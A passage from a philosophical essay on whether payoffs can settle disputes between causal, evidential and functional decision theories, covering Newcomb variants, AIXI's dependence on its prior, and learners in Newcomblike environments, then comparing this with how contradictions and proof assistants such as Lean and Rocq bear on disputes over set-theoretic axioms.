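Poincaré objected that measurements test a geometry only together with some physics. In much the same way, payoffs test a decision theory only together with a view of what counts as success. Physicists could agree to treat their measuring rods as rigid before arguing about the results, but decision theorists cannot so easily agree to treat average payoffs as the measure of a good choice, because that is much of what they disagree about. A developer avoids this difficulty if the predictor will examine her finished system, because the payoffs are then effects of her design even under CDT.

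### Weights over every possible environment

An agent can sometimes get her weights by counting. From records of a thousand past encounters, she can estimate how many involved predictors. But an agent facing environments nobody has recorded needs another source, and the most ambitious proposal is to weight environments by their simplicity.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts, receives observations and rewards, and tries to maximise its future reward. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each one a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so each additional bit halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as apparently the first sound and complete theory of a "universal optimal rational agent".

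The length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. This hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions. If the sequence it has to predict follows a computable rule, switching to another universal machine (one that can run any program) changes the total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

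They describe an agent whose weights make it follow an arbitrary policy for fear of losing all future reward. The policy can be any that a computer could follow, however foolish, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The construction starts with an ordinary mixture of environments and adds one that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent keeps to the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the added environment gives zero reward forever. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

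An agent assigns probability 10/11 to getting nothing if it departs from the policy, so departing is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. It will therefore keep to the policy whenever it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1. It will never discover its mistake, because while it obeys, the two possibilities predict the same observations, and nothing it sees can change their relative weights. If the policy is to predict a sequence of bits and get only every third one right, AIXI will keep following it, although tossing a coin would be right half the time.

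An agent can get stuck in a similar way in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose it always takes both boxes and nearly always finds the opaque one empty. It would see this whether it faced an accurate predictor or someone who almost never fills the box. To find out which, it would have to take only the opaque box a few times, but it would never do so if it were already convinced that this would just waste $1,000 each time.

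The result also affects how one scores agents. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all these environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own machine. But Leike and Hutter show that there are other machines on which AIXI scores close to 0 and the best agents score close to 1. There are also machines on which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

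A policy can be tested without weights by requiring only that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI passes this test, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that, once they first act differently, rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing. So when applied to all computable environments, the test excludes no policy, however badly that policy does in the environments people care about.

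These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The existence of bad weights does not show that a reasonable person would choose them. But ruling out the machines requires a definition of what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define this by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate one another, and found that his method gives no answer. Requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one leaves the original problem in place, because one would still have to choose the standard machine.

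An agent can rely less on its starting weights if it explores more. One modified agent, BayesExp, comes to perform as well as possible on average over time, whichever machine one uses. But it has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap that no agent can escape, since it then performs as well as any agent could there. Leike and Hutter find that agents with different starting weights end up performing about equally well in a class of environments where they can always get back to where they were, provided that they also care enough about the distant future. The agents' performance may never converge in environments where one mistake can be permanent.

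### What a developer could settle by counting

Two developers who both want the highest average payoff might disagree about how often their system will meet a predictor. Suppose neither expects contrarians, and one thinks predictors make up 0.05% of cases while the other thinks they make up 1%. The first will calculate that taking one box loses $510 on average, and the second that it gains $8,800. They can settle this without agreeing on whether CDT or EDT is correct, by examining a large enough sample of cases, as Lobachevsky hoped to settle the geometry of space by observing the stars.

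They have much less evidence if the system will meet kinds of predictors that nobody has observed. They can then agree on every payoff in the table and still weight the rows differently. More data will help only if the system has the resources to run the experiments and can survive its mistakes. Suppose a third developer follows CDT, and her system faces boxes that somebody filled before she began work. She could accept all the others' estimates and still build the system to take both boxes.

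## Whether results can referee between decision theories

Decisions have payoffs, so decision theorists seem to have a way of settling disputes that set theorists lack for questions like the continuum hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers end up far richer on average than two-boxers, and both camps accept this. If the point of choosing well is to get what one wants, this difference should count in favor of one-boxing.

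### The argument from the winnings

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a version of the argument by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They start from the fact that one-boxing has the higher average return, which everyone can see in advance. Anyone who follows CDT therefore takes an option that foreseeably does worse, so Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box.

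Both camps want money, and money can be counted, so the argument doesn't depend on a shared intuition about causes or evidence. Yudkowsky turned this into a method for the whole subject. In a passage quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, he proposes to "start by looking at the agents who leave with a lot of money" and to work out from them what is reasonable. The essay objects that somebody could pay people for honestly believing the conclusion of a bad argument, which would make them richer without making the argument any better.

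Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave causal theorists a reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They hold that a rational person asks what would happen if she performed each act, and they conclude from Newcomb's problem that if a good predictor rewards people whom she expects to choose irrationally, those people will get rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) agrees but prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, because the choice does not cause the reward. The million goes to people who were already disposed to take one box before they chose, and choosing one box only costs them $1,000.

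Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene (2018) repeats in *Success-First Decision Theories*, illustrates the reply. On Monday a psychologist offers someone a $1,000 note. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse the note, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept it. Whatever is in the account, she will be $1,000 richer if she accepts than if she refuses.

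Greene thinks causal theorists should not say that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone expected to take one box, whether or not doing so is irrational. Someone who thinks that taking both boxes is rational should accept that rational people end up poorer in this case.

### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis asked whether evidential theorists have to accept the same moral. If a predictor could impoverish the followers of any theory, the poverty of CDT's followers would not count against CDT in particular. So he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards.

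No such predictor is possible. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box if taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, and two boxes if the difference is smaller. That leaves three cases:

- Suppose EDT condemns taking one box. The predictor then leaves the million for expected one-boxers, so the difference is close to 1, and EDT favours one box after all.
- Suppose EDT condemns taking two. She then leaves the million for expected two-boxers, so the difference is close to −1, and EDT favours two boxes.
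- Suppose EDT is indifferent. Neither choice is then irrational, so she never leaves the million. The difference is 0, but indifference requires it to be 0.001.

If a good predictor announces that she will reward a choice, EDT then recommends that choice. Someone who follows EDT therefore can't expect, while choosing, that the option EDT rejects will bring a much larger reward. Someone who follows CDT can expect this of the option CDT rejects, as happens in Newcomb's problem.

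Lewis concluded that this is "a standoff" rather than a victory for EDT. Causal and evidential theorists can keep disagreeing about whether the causal theorists' poverty proves anything, without either side contradicting itself. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) also argues that the difference in winnings does not resolve the debate.

### Which winnings to compare

Both sides agree on every number in this table:

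| What the two players find | One-boxer gets | Two-boxer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes each usually meets, with a 99% accurate predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| A full opaque box for both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An empty opaque box for both | $0 | $1,000 |

The first row favours taking one box, and the other two favour taking both. A causal theorist thinks the first row is unfair because the one-boxer had more money in front of her. An evidential theorist thinks the other rows leave out what the choice reveals about the box.

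Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores this disagreement through a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe wants to compare them over many rounds in which both face a full box equally often. Erica objects that this is unfair for a different reason. Suppose the predictor sets up the boxes for someone who always takes two, and then the same boxes are given to someone who always takes one. The predictor will be wrong about the second player nearly every time, so the comparison is between a predictable player and an unpredictable one.

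Chloe stops looking for a shared set of rounds and decides to measure how much more a choice brings than the alternative would have, much as one judges an heir's investments separately from his inheritance. With a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxers have an average of $11,000 available and take all of it, while one-boxers have an average of $991,000 available and leave $1,000 behind.

Chloe's measure has an awkward result in another game. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so people who take X average $10 and give up $10 by not taking Y. People who take Y get $20 but could expect $90 from X, so they give up $70. Chloe therefore has to take X, because the people who take it give up less, even though they also end up with less. She accepts this, but Erica finds it silly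 and keeps her own measure, which is the average amount people end up with.

Erica's measure is EDT's expected value, while Chloe counts only the difference an act makes. Even if they agree on every payout, they can't say who won until they settle their original dispute.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to undermine the causal theorist's claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get the million. In a typical Frankfurt case, somebody will make a man vote a certain way if he is about to do otherwise, but never has to intervene because the man votes that way on his own. Many philosophers say the man could not have voted differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual account of such cases can't use the defence about opportunities. This is a challenge for some causal theorists, but others can reject the usual account.

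### Restricting the test to fair problems

No theory does well against someone who punishes people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than functional decision theory. If it means something closer to causal dependence, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a third reading on which followers of functional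 decision theory do best over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to the theory, so a critic has no reason to adopt it.

Whether refusing blackmail gets better results than paying depends on when one starts counting the results. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people seldom threaten those who would refuse. She may well do better over a lifetime if she is someone who would refuse, but once she has received the threat, she does far better by paying.

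Schwarz would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thinks that selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove it is the right test. He points out that an engineer who wanted a system to resist blackmail could leave CDT in place and change what the system cares about. A system with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse under CDT.

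The philosopher William MacAskill gave a starker example in his 2019 essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two boxes. She can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will kill her if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor placed the bomb because she forecast that the agent would take the right box. If she had forecast the left box, she would have put nothing in either. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, since an agent disposed to do that will almost always find it empty and save $100.

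A defender can say that the policy does better on average, because almost nobody who follows it will ever see the bomb. But MacAskill's agent has seen it, and he finds it absurd to advise her to burn to death. Both sides accept the calculation but disagree about whether she should care how the policy does in cases she knows she is not in.

Schwarz describes a case in which a follower of functional decision theory does worse than a follower of CDT even over a whole lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist. So the theory tells him to have children, and his life is worse than that of a CDT follower in his position.

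### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene explains the two ways of scoring Newcomb's problem by comparing decision theory to experimental science. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for everything else and measures the effect. If she varies the act, she has to hold the contents of the boxes fixed, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000. If she varies the theory that people follow, the predictor's forecasts vary too, and theories that recommend taking one box win easily. On this account, a one-boxer can share the causal theorist's interest in effects, but she is interested in the effects of adopting a theory.

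Greene calls theories designed to pass the second test "success-first". The reason for preferring this test is that it would be odd if being rational held a person back, once differences in ability, belief and luck are set aside. Greene also excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they follow. If a demon kills followers of CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who received a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is useless. Newcomb's problem is allowed because the predictor responds to the choice she expects, not to the theory behind it.

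According to Greene, EDT's success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty. Somebody who takes only one box in the transparent case could ask EDT's followers why they aren't rich. Gallow's Erica answers that a person who sees a million and a person who sees an empty box have different evidence, so they are not making the same choice and we can't compare their winnings. Her answer is coherent, but it sounds a lot like Chloe's complaint that one-boxers had better boxes.

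A success-first theory must also get a medical case right. Susan enjoys smoking, and believes that smokers get cancer more often only because a single condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the condition. If she followed a theory on which she should give up smoking, she would lose the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer.

None of the success-first theories that Greene examines closely is entirely satisfactory. Edward McClennen's agent sticks to the plans she has made, but she takes both boxes if she hears about the predictor too late to make one. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence, so she has to estimate how likely she was to be living before the prediction, and it is hard to see how she could.

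If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory could not have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment would then test whatever produced the agent rather than the theory itself. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box in that case. So people who agree to judge theories by their results can disagree about when the experiment begins.

### Games that evidential theorists lose

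Wells thinks that winnings are evidence of rationality when everyone had an equal opportunity to win. To show what goes wrong otherwise, he imagines an observer who fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, the one-boxers will be richer, even though the only effect of their choice was to lose them $1,000. Wells compares this to a Newcomb predictor who relies on a brain scan. An evidential theorist can reply that people know the colour of their own eyes, so their choice gives them no new evidence about what is in the box, and under EDT they should take both boxes too.

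Wells then describes a game meant to be fair to everyone. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying gets her nothing extra, so she should take it for free, which is worth $1,000 on average.

A predictor now forecasts whether the player will pay. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases he sets the light by tossing a coin. She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

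Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and a follower of EDT sees that the light is on. If she pays, he must have expected it, and in that case a lit light means that the box holds the cheque. Her choices come out as follows:

| Light | Pay $3,000 | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 for certain | 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = about $2,667 |
| Off | 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = about −$3,667 | −$4,000 for certain |

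She will pay no matter what the light shows. Before looking, she knows this and regrets it, because she loses an average of $2,000 by paying. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains an average of $1,000.

An evidential theorist might say that a follower of EDT loses only because she can't commit herself in advance. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit themselves either, and they still end up richer. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which his claim is true. He identifies four decision problems that the example might describe, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also claims to have a case in which followers of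 CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

The objection, as Weatherson explains it, is that the two players do not start in equivalent positions, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson replies that this objection would also undermine the original argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one, so their beliefs differ there too.

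Weatherson has another game that avoids the objection. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has already predicted her strategy, but has not seen the coin. It hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed, choosing at random if her answer is no help. She receives:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
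| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because she expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which gets her 44. But her answers always reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42. The version of CDT that Chloe arrives at says "Up" after tails as well. The demon learns nothing from that answer, and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

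Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently argue from winnings, not that EDT is false. With a prize of 50 instead of 400, this version of CDT averages only 39.5, and EDT does better. But the two theories differ only on what the agent should say after tails, when that prize is no longer available. The size of the prize doesn't affect either theory's recommendation at that point, yet it determines which theory has the better average. Policy-based theories may escape this criticism, because their recommendations do depend on prizes the agent can no longer get.

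Followers of CDT face a similar embarrassment in a game by Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021). The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. After choosing, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She trusts his predictions, so she will bet that he was right.

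If she thinks he expected her to take one box, then under CDT she should take one, and she ends up with $125 in total. Given the same prediction, she would have made $175 by taking both boxes and betting against him. Ahmed argues that if causal theorists reject one-boxing because the alternative would have done better, they should reject this pair of choices too. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice, and that she knows she will bet on the predictor later. An evidential theorist could defend paying to avoid the light in the same way.

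### What learners trained on payoffs settle on

One could try to avoid the argument over scoring by letting a machine learn from its winnings. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Their learners estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards can depend both on the action the learner takes and on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

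They proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one under which every action it still chooses is the best available given that policy. Such a policy need not earn the most. Suppose a predictor can see that the learner will take one box with probability q, but can't foresee the random draw that decides each round. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever action the draw selects, so taking both pays $1,000 more on average, whatever q is. The learner can therefore settle only on taking both, which will earn it $1,000 a round, although always taking one box would earn it $1,000,000.

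The result is different if the predictor also foresees the draw. The box is then full in exactly the rounds when the learner takes one box, so its estimates match EDT's expected values and it learns to take one box. Payoffs can therefore train a system to take one box or both, depending on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some problems a learner will normally never settle on it.

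### What a contradiction can decide

Set theory does have a test of its own, since a contradiction refutes a set of axioms. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom. Roughly, the axiom is that some map from the universe of sets into itself moves some sets but preserves every truth about them. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that this contradicts ZFC. People who disagreed about what makes an axiom plausible could all check the proof.

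But Kunen's proof relies on the axiom of choice, and nobody has shown that Reinhardt's axiom contradicts ZF alone. The contradiction shows that one can't keep both axioms, but it doesn't show which one to give up. Most set theorists already had other reasons to keep choice.

The test cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, because neither answer adds a contradiction to ZFC. Surviving the test also does not show that an axiom is true, or even consistent, because a contradiction may still turn up.

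Checking an axiom's consequences by calculation tests little more than whether the axiom is consistent with ZFC. Suppose an axiom implies that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, and a computer finds one. Ordinary arithmetic can verify the solution, so anyone who adds the axiom to ZFC can prove both that the equation has a solution and that it has none.

Payoffs are available much more often, because every decision has them, and they can also expose plainly bad rules. Without the predictor and the light, someone who always pays $3,000 for Wells's box will lose an average of $2,000 a round, and neither CDT nor EDT recommends doing so. But in that simple game the choice gives no evidence about what is in the box, so the two theories agree anyway.

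Refuting either theory as decisively as Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom within ZFC would require showing that it fails by a standard its own defenders accept. Wells comes fairly close, since a follower of EDT in his game can foresee that she would do better if she followed CDT. But she can say without contradicting herself that paying $2,000 to avoid seeing the light is the best she can do, given how she would choose after seeing it. She may still regret being the kind of agent who would choose that way.

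## What proof assistants have and have not unified

Ahmed and Wells disagree partly about what Wells's game involves, so they can't agree on who loses it. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants make this kind of misunderstanding less likely. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the stated axioms and definitions. People who reject each other's axioms can use these programs to check each other's theorems, but doing so has not led them to accept those axioms.

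### How a proof assistant works

Most proof assistants leave the final check to a small part of the program, the kernel. The rest of the program may search for proofs, fill in routine steps or use suggestions from an AI system. Mistakes there do no harm if the kernel is correct, because it rejects any proof with a faulty step. People can guard against mistakes in the kernel by writing a second one. Carneiro (2024) presents *Lean4Lean*, an independent checker for Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers have favoured. It is 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original kernel and can check the whole of Lean's main library.

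A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant. *A direct proof of Infinity in NF-0* (2026) warns that a check in Lean establishes a theorem only for the exact definitions in the code. Turning that result into a theorem about a different axiom system requires a further proof.

The main systems start from different foundations. Mizar and Metamath use set theory, and the others use type theory. In type theory, every expression has a type, such as "whole number", and the program rejects expressions whose types do not fit together. Rocq and Lean use dependent type theories, in which a type can mention a value, as in "list of length n". They also treat a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so checking a proof means checking that it has the right type.

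| System | Foundation | Excluded middle and choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, which adds to ZFC an axiom placing every set inside a much larger one | Both included |
| Metamath | Mostly ZFC, though users can enter other axioms | Both included in its main library |
| Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light | Simple type theory | Both included |
| Rocq, formerly Coq | Dependent type theory | Neither by default, but users can add them |
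| Lean | Dependent type theory, closely related to Rocq's | Choice is an axiom, excluded middle follows from it, and the main library uses both throughout |
| Cubical Agda | Dependent type theory with univalence, the principle that equivalent types are equal | Neither by default |

### Translating sets into types and back

Logicians have shown that some of these foundations have nearly the same strength, though they look very different. Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* translates in both directions between set theory and the type theory behind Rocq. A set becomes a tree whose branches are the trees of its members. Two trees represent the same set if they differ only in the order or repetition of their branches. In the other direction, a type becomes a set, and a proposition becomes a set with one member if it is true and none if it is false.

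Type theories of this kind have a series of universes, which are types whose members are types. Werner matches the number of universes to the number of inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro (2026) states in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that a type theory with n + 2 universes and an axiom of choice can interpret ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Results like these imply that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

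*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same sentences about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if somebody proves in Lean that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, a set theorist who accepts those cardinals should believe it. Knowing only that Lean is consistent would not be enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false claims, such as the claim that ZFC is inconsistent.

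Lean has checked only the half of Bresolin and Mamino's argument that carries theorems from set theory into Lean. The other half uses a model of Lean that Carneiro described in 2019. Blanqui and Vaishnav report in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) that Carneiro says a different proof in his 2019 work, about how Lean assigns types, is incorrect. The error may not affect the model, but people who compare proof assistants still rely partly on proofs that no machine has checked.

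Bresolin and Mamino's theorem also means that Lean leaves open many of the questions about projective sets that ZFC leaves open, because inaccessible cardinals do not settle them. The theorem does not cover the continuum hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns sets of real numbers, and proof assistants have not decided it. The survey *Foundations* (2020) cites Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn's formalisation of forcing and of the proof that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis. Their work makes the independence result more certain.

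Systems can also differ on steps that set theorists barely notice. If every x in a set has exactly one suitable y, then in set theory the pairs (x, y) form a function. In Rocq and Lean, a function has to produce y, and a proof that y exists does not supply one, so this step needs an axiom. In homotopy type theory, which includes univalence, the step can be proved.

Logicians had reason to expect that, without such an axiom, a type theory like Lean's would be much weaker than ZF. Carneiro proved that excluded middle is enough to prevent this, since Lean's type theory with excluded middle but without choice proves that ZF is consistent. He checked the proof in Lean, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list for this theorem is empty because excluded middle is a condition in its statement. A constructivist can therefore accept the theorem while denying that its condition holds.

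### A theorem that changes when it moves

Writing a separate translator for every pair of proof assistants would take far too long. Dedukti is a language that can describe the rules of many logics, so it can serve as a shared format. Users translate a proof into Dedukti and from there into another system. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, used it to translate a library of more than 20,000 theorems from HOL Light to Rocq. The translated proofs took up 91 gigabytes, and Rocq took 21 hours to check them.

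Matching the definitions was harder than translating the logic. HOL Light and Rocq define the real numbers differently, so a literal translation would have produced theorems about a version of the real numbers unfamiliar to Rocq's users. Blanqui and Gontard had to prove that the two versions have the same structure, and they did the same for lists, integers and many other definitions. These proofs take about 8,000 lines.

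Rocq's users gained the ratio test, among other theorems. By this test, a series converges if, for some number c below 1, each term is eventually at most c times the size of the term before. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … converges to 2. HOL Light's version is more general than the one in most textbooks because it also covers the sum of any subset of the terms.

A constructivist cannot accept this version. Take the series 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which passes the test with c = 1/2, and number the positions from 0. Let s contain 0 if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and be empty otherwise. The sum over s is 1 if the claim about primes is true and 0 if it is false. For a constructivist, a real number is something one can calculate as closely as one likes. To accept that this sum exists, she would need a way to calculate it to within a quarter, and that would settle the claim about primes.

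Blanqui and Gontard's translation therefore adds three axioms to Rocq:

- Two functions are equal if they always give the same result.
- Two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- From a proof that something with a certain property exists, one can obtain an example.

Together, these axioms imply excluded middle. Adding them was not obviously safe, because they contradict the logic of older versions of Rocq. Rocq's developers changed that logic partly so that people could use the axioms.

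Someone who prefers not to add the axioms can instead restate the theorem to require a method for telling whether each number is in s. She can then calculate how many terms to add for any desired accuracy. If c is between 0 and 1, and the terms have begun to shrink as the test requires, everything after a given term adds up to at most c/(1 − c) times that term's size.

A more mechanical approach is to weaken the statement. *Kuroda's Translation for the λΠ-Calculus Modulo Theory and Dedukti* (2024) describes a tool that turns classical proofs into constructive ones by inserting double negations into the statements they prove. For example, a constructivist can prove the double negation of "P or not P" for any proposition P. Suppose "P or not P" led to a contradiction. Then P would lead to one too, so P would be false. But then "P or not P" would hold, which contradicts the supposition.

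Both camps can check the proof of the ratio test that uses the three axioms and the proof of the restated version that doesn't, and agree that both are correct. They still disagree about whether the sum over s exists in the example with the primes.

Moving proofs in the other direction, from Rocq to HOL Light, is much harder because it requires eliminating types that depend on values, and nobody knows how to do this in general. Blanqui and Vaishnav have begun translating Lean into Dedukti, but so far their program has worked only on test files and small libraries.

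### New Foundations

The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations in 1937. Unlike ZFC, it has a set that contains everything. Quine avoided Russell's paradox by limiting which descriptions define a set. It must be possible to number the variables in a description so that wherever "x is a member of y" appears, the number for y is one higher than the number for x. This rules out "x is not a member of x", because x would need two different numbers. It allows "x is equal to x", which is true of everything and so defines the set of everything.

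For decades nobody could show that Quine's system was consistent. Holmes set out a proof more than fifty pages long in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (2015). When a check of his proof in Lean was reportedly almost finished, Ash and Clarke-Doane remarked that it would establish the result "even if no one besides Holmes can follow the proof". In 2024 Holmes and Wilshaw presented the formal version, which *On the consistency of NF via Fuzzy Forcing* (2025) called a significant advance awaiting final peer review. The reviewers' task is now easier, because they mainly have to confirm that the definitions in the code describe Quine's system rather than follow every step.

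Mathematicians thus have strong reason to agree that New Foundations is consistent, a question that had been open for nearly 90 years. But Ernst Specker proved in 1953 that the axiom of choice is false in New Foundations, so the system contradicts ZFC. Someone who believes ZFC can accept that New Foundations is consistent and still think it is false. The consistency proof is also unlikely to make the system popular. Gödel's consistency proof helped the axiom of choice because mathematicians already relied on the axiom, but few rely on New Foundations.

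### Why so many people use Lean

Lean's main library, mathlib, contained more than 200,000 theorems by 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, with proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contained no "sorry", the keyword Lean's users write in place of an unproved step. Lean's check of a proof does not cover attribution, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

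On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal version. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more.

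Riehl, whom Clarke-Doane quotes, has proposed that mathematicians not count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a complete formal version, a proof assistant has accepted that version, and human experts have vetted both. By this standard, more than half of OpenAI's main results were not yet proofs.

Lean's foundations can hardly explain why people would choose it over Rocq, because the two systems are so closely related. *Mathematical Formalized Problem Solving and Theorem Proving in Different Fields* (2024) argues for type theory on the grounds that set theory permits meaningless questions, such as whether the set of real numbers is a member of 0. Lean rejects that question because the types do not fit. This might be a reason to prefer Lean to Mizar or Metamath, but HOL Light and Rocq have types too. Lean's library uses excluded middle and choice freely, as most mathematicians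 do, and this may contribute to its popularity, but Rocq's users can add both.

Network effects are a better explanation. Blanqui and Gontard list results that have been formalized in only one system because formalizing them took years. Only Rocq has the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups, only Isabelle/HOL has Green's theorem from calculus, and only Lean has a definition of Scholze's perfectoid spaces, which are important in number theory. Someone who wants to prove a theorem about perfectoid spaces will therefore probably use Lean, which gives the next person one more reason to do the same. Easy and reliable translation would weaken this effect, but it does not yet exist for Lean.

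Lean is also useful to AI developers as a source of training data. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that one cannot hire enough people to grade the long proofs a model writes during training. Lean can grade them automatically. On a Lean community forum (2025), one user recalled companies generating large amounts of Lean text and training systems on the problems they had formalised.

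But training data cannot explain how Lean first became popular, because mathematicians such as Han and van Doorn were formalising advanced results in 2019, before language models could write such proofs. AI systems can also learn mathematics without Lean. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a model that scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without using other software.

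Most likely, mathematicians built up Lean's library first, and AI developers then chose Lean because of it. The developers are now expanding the library, which gives other people more reason to use it. Lean is spreading through use, much as the axiom of choice did, and this gives a constructivist no reason to think that Lean's axioms are true.

### What formalising decision theory could settle

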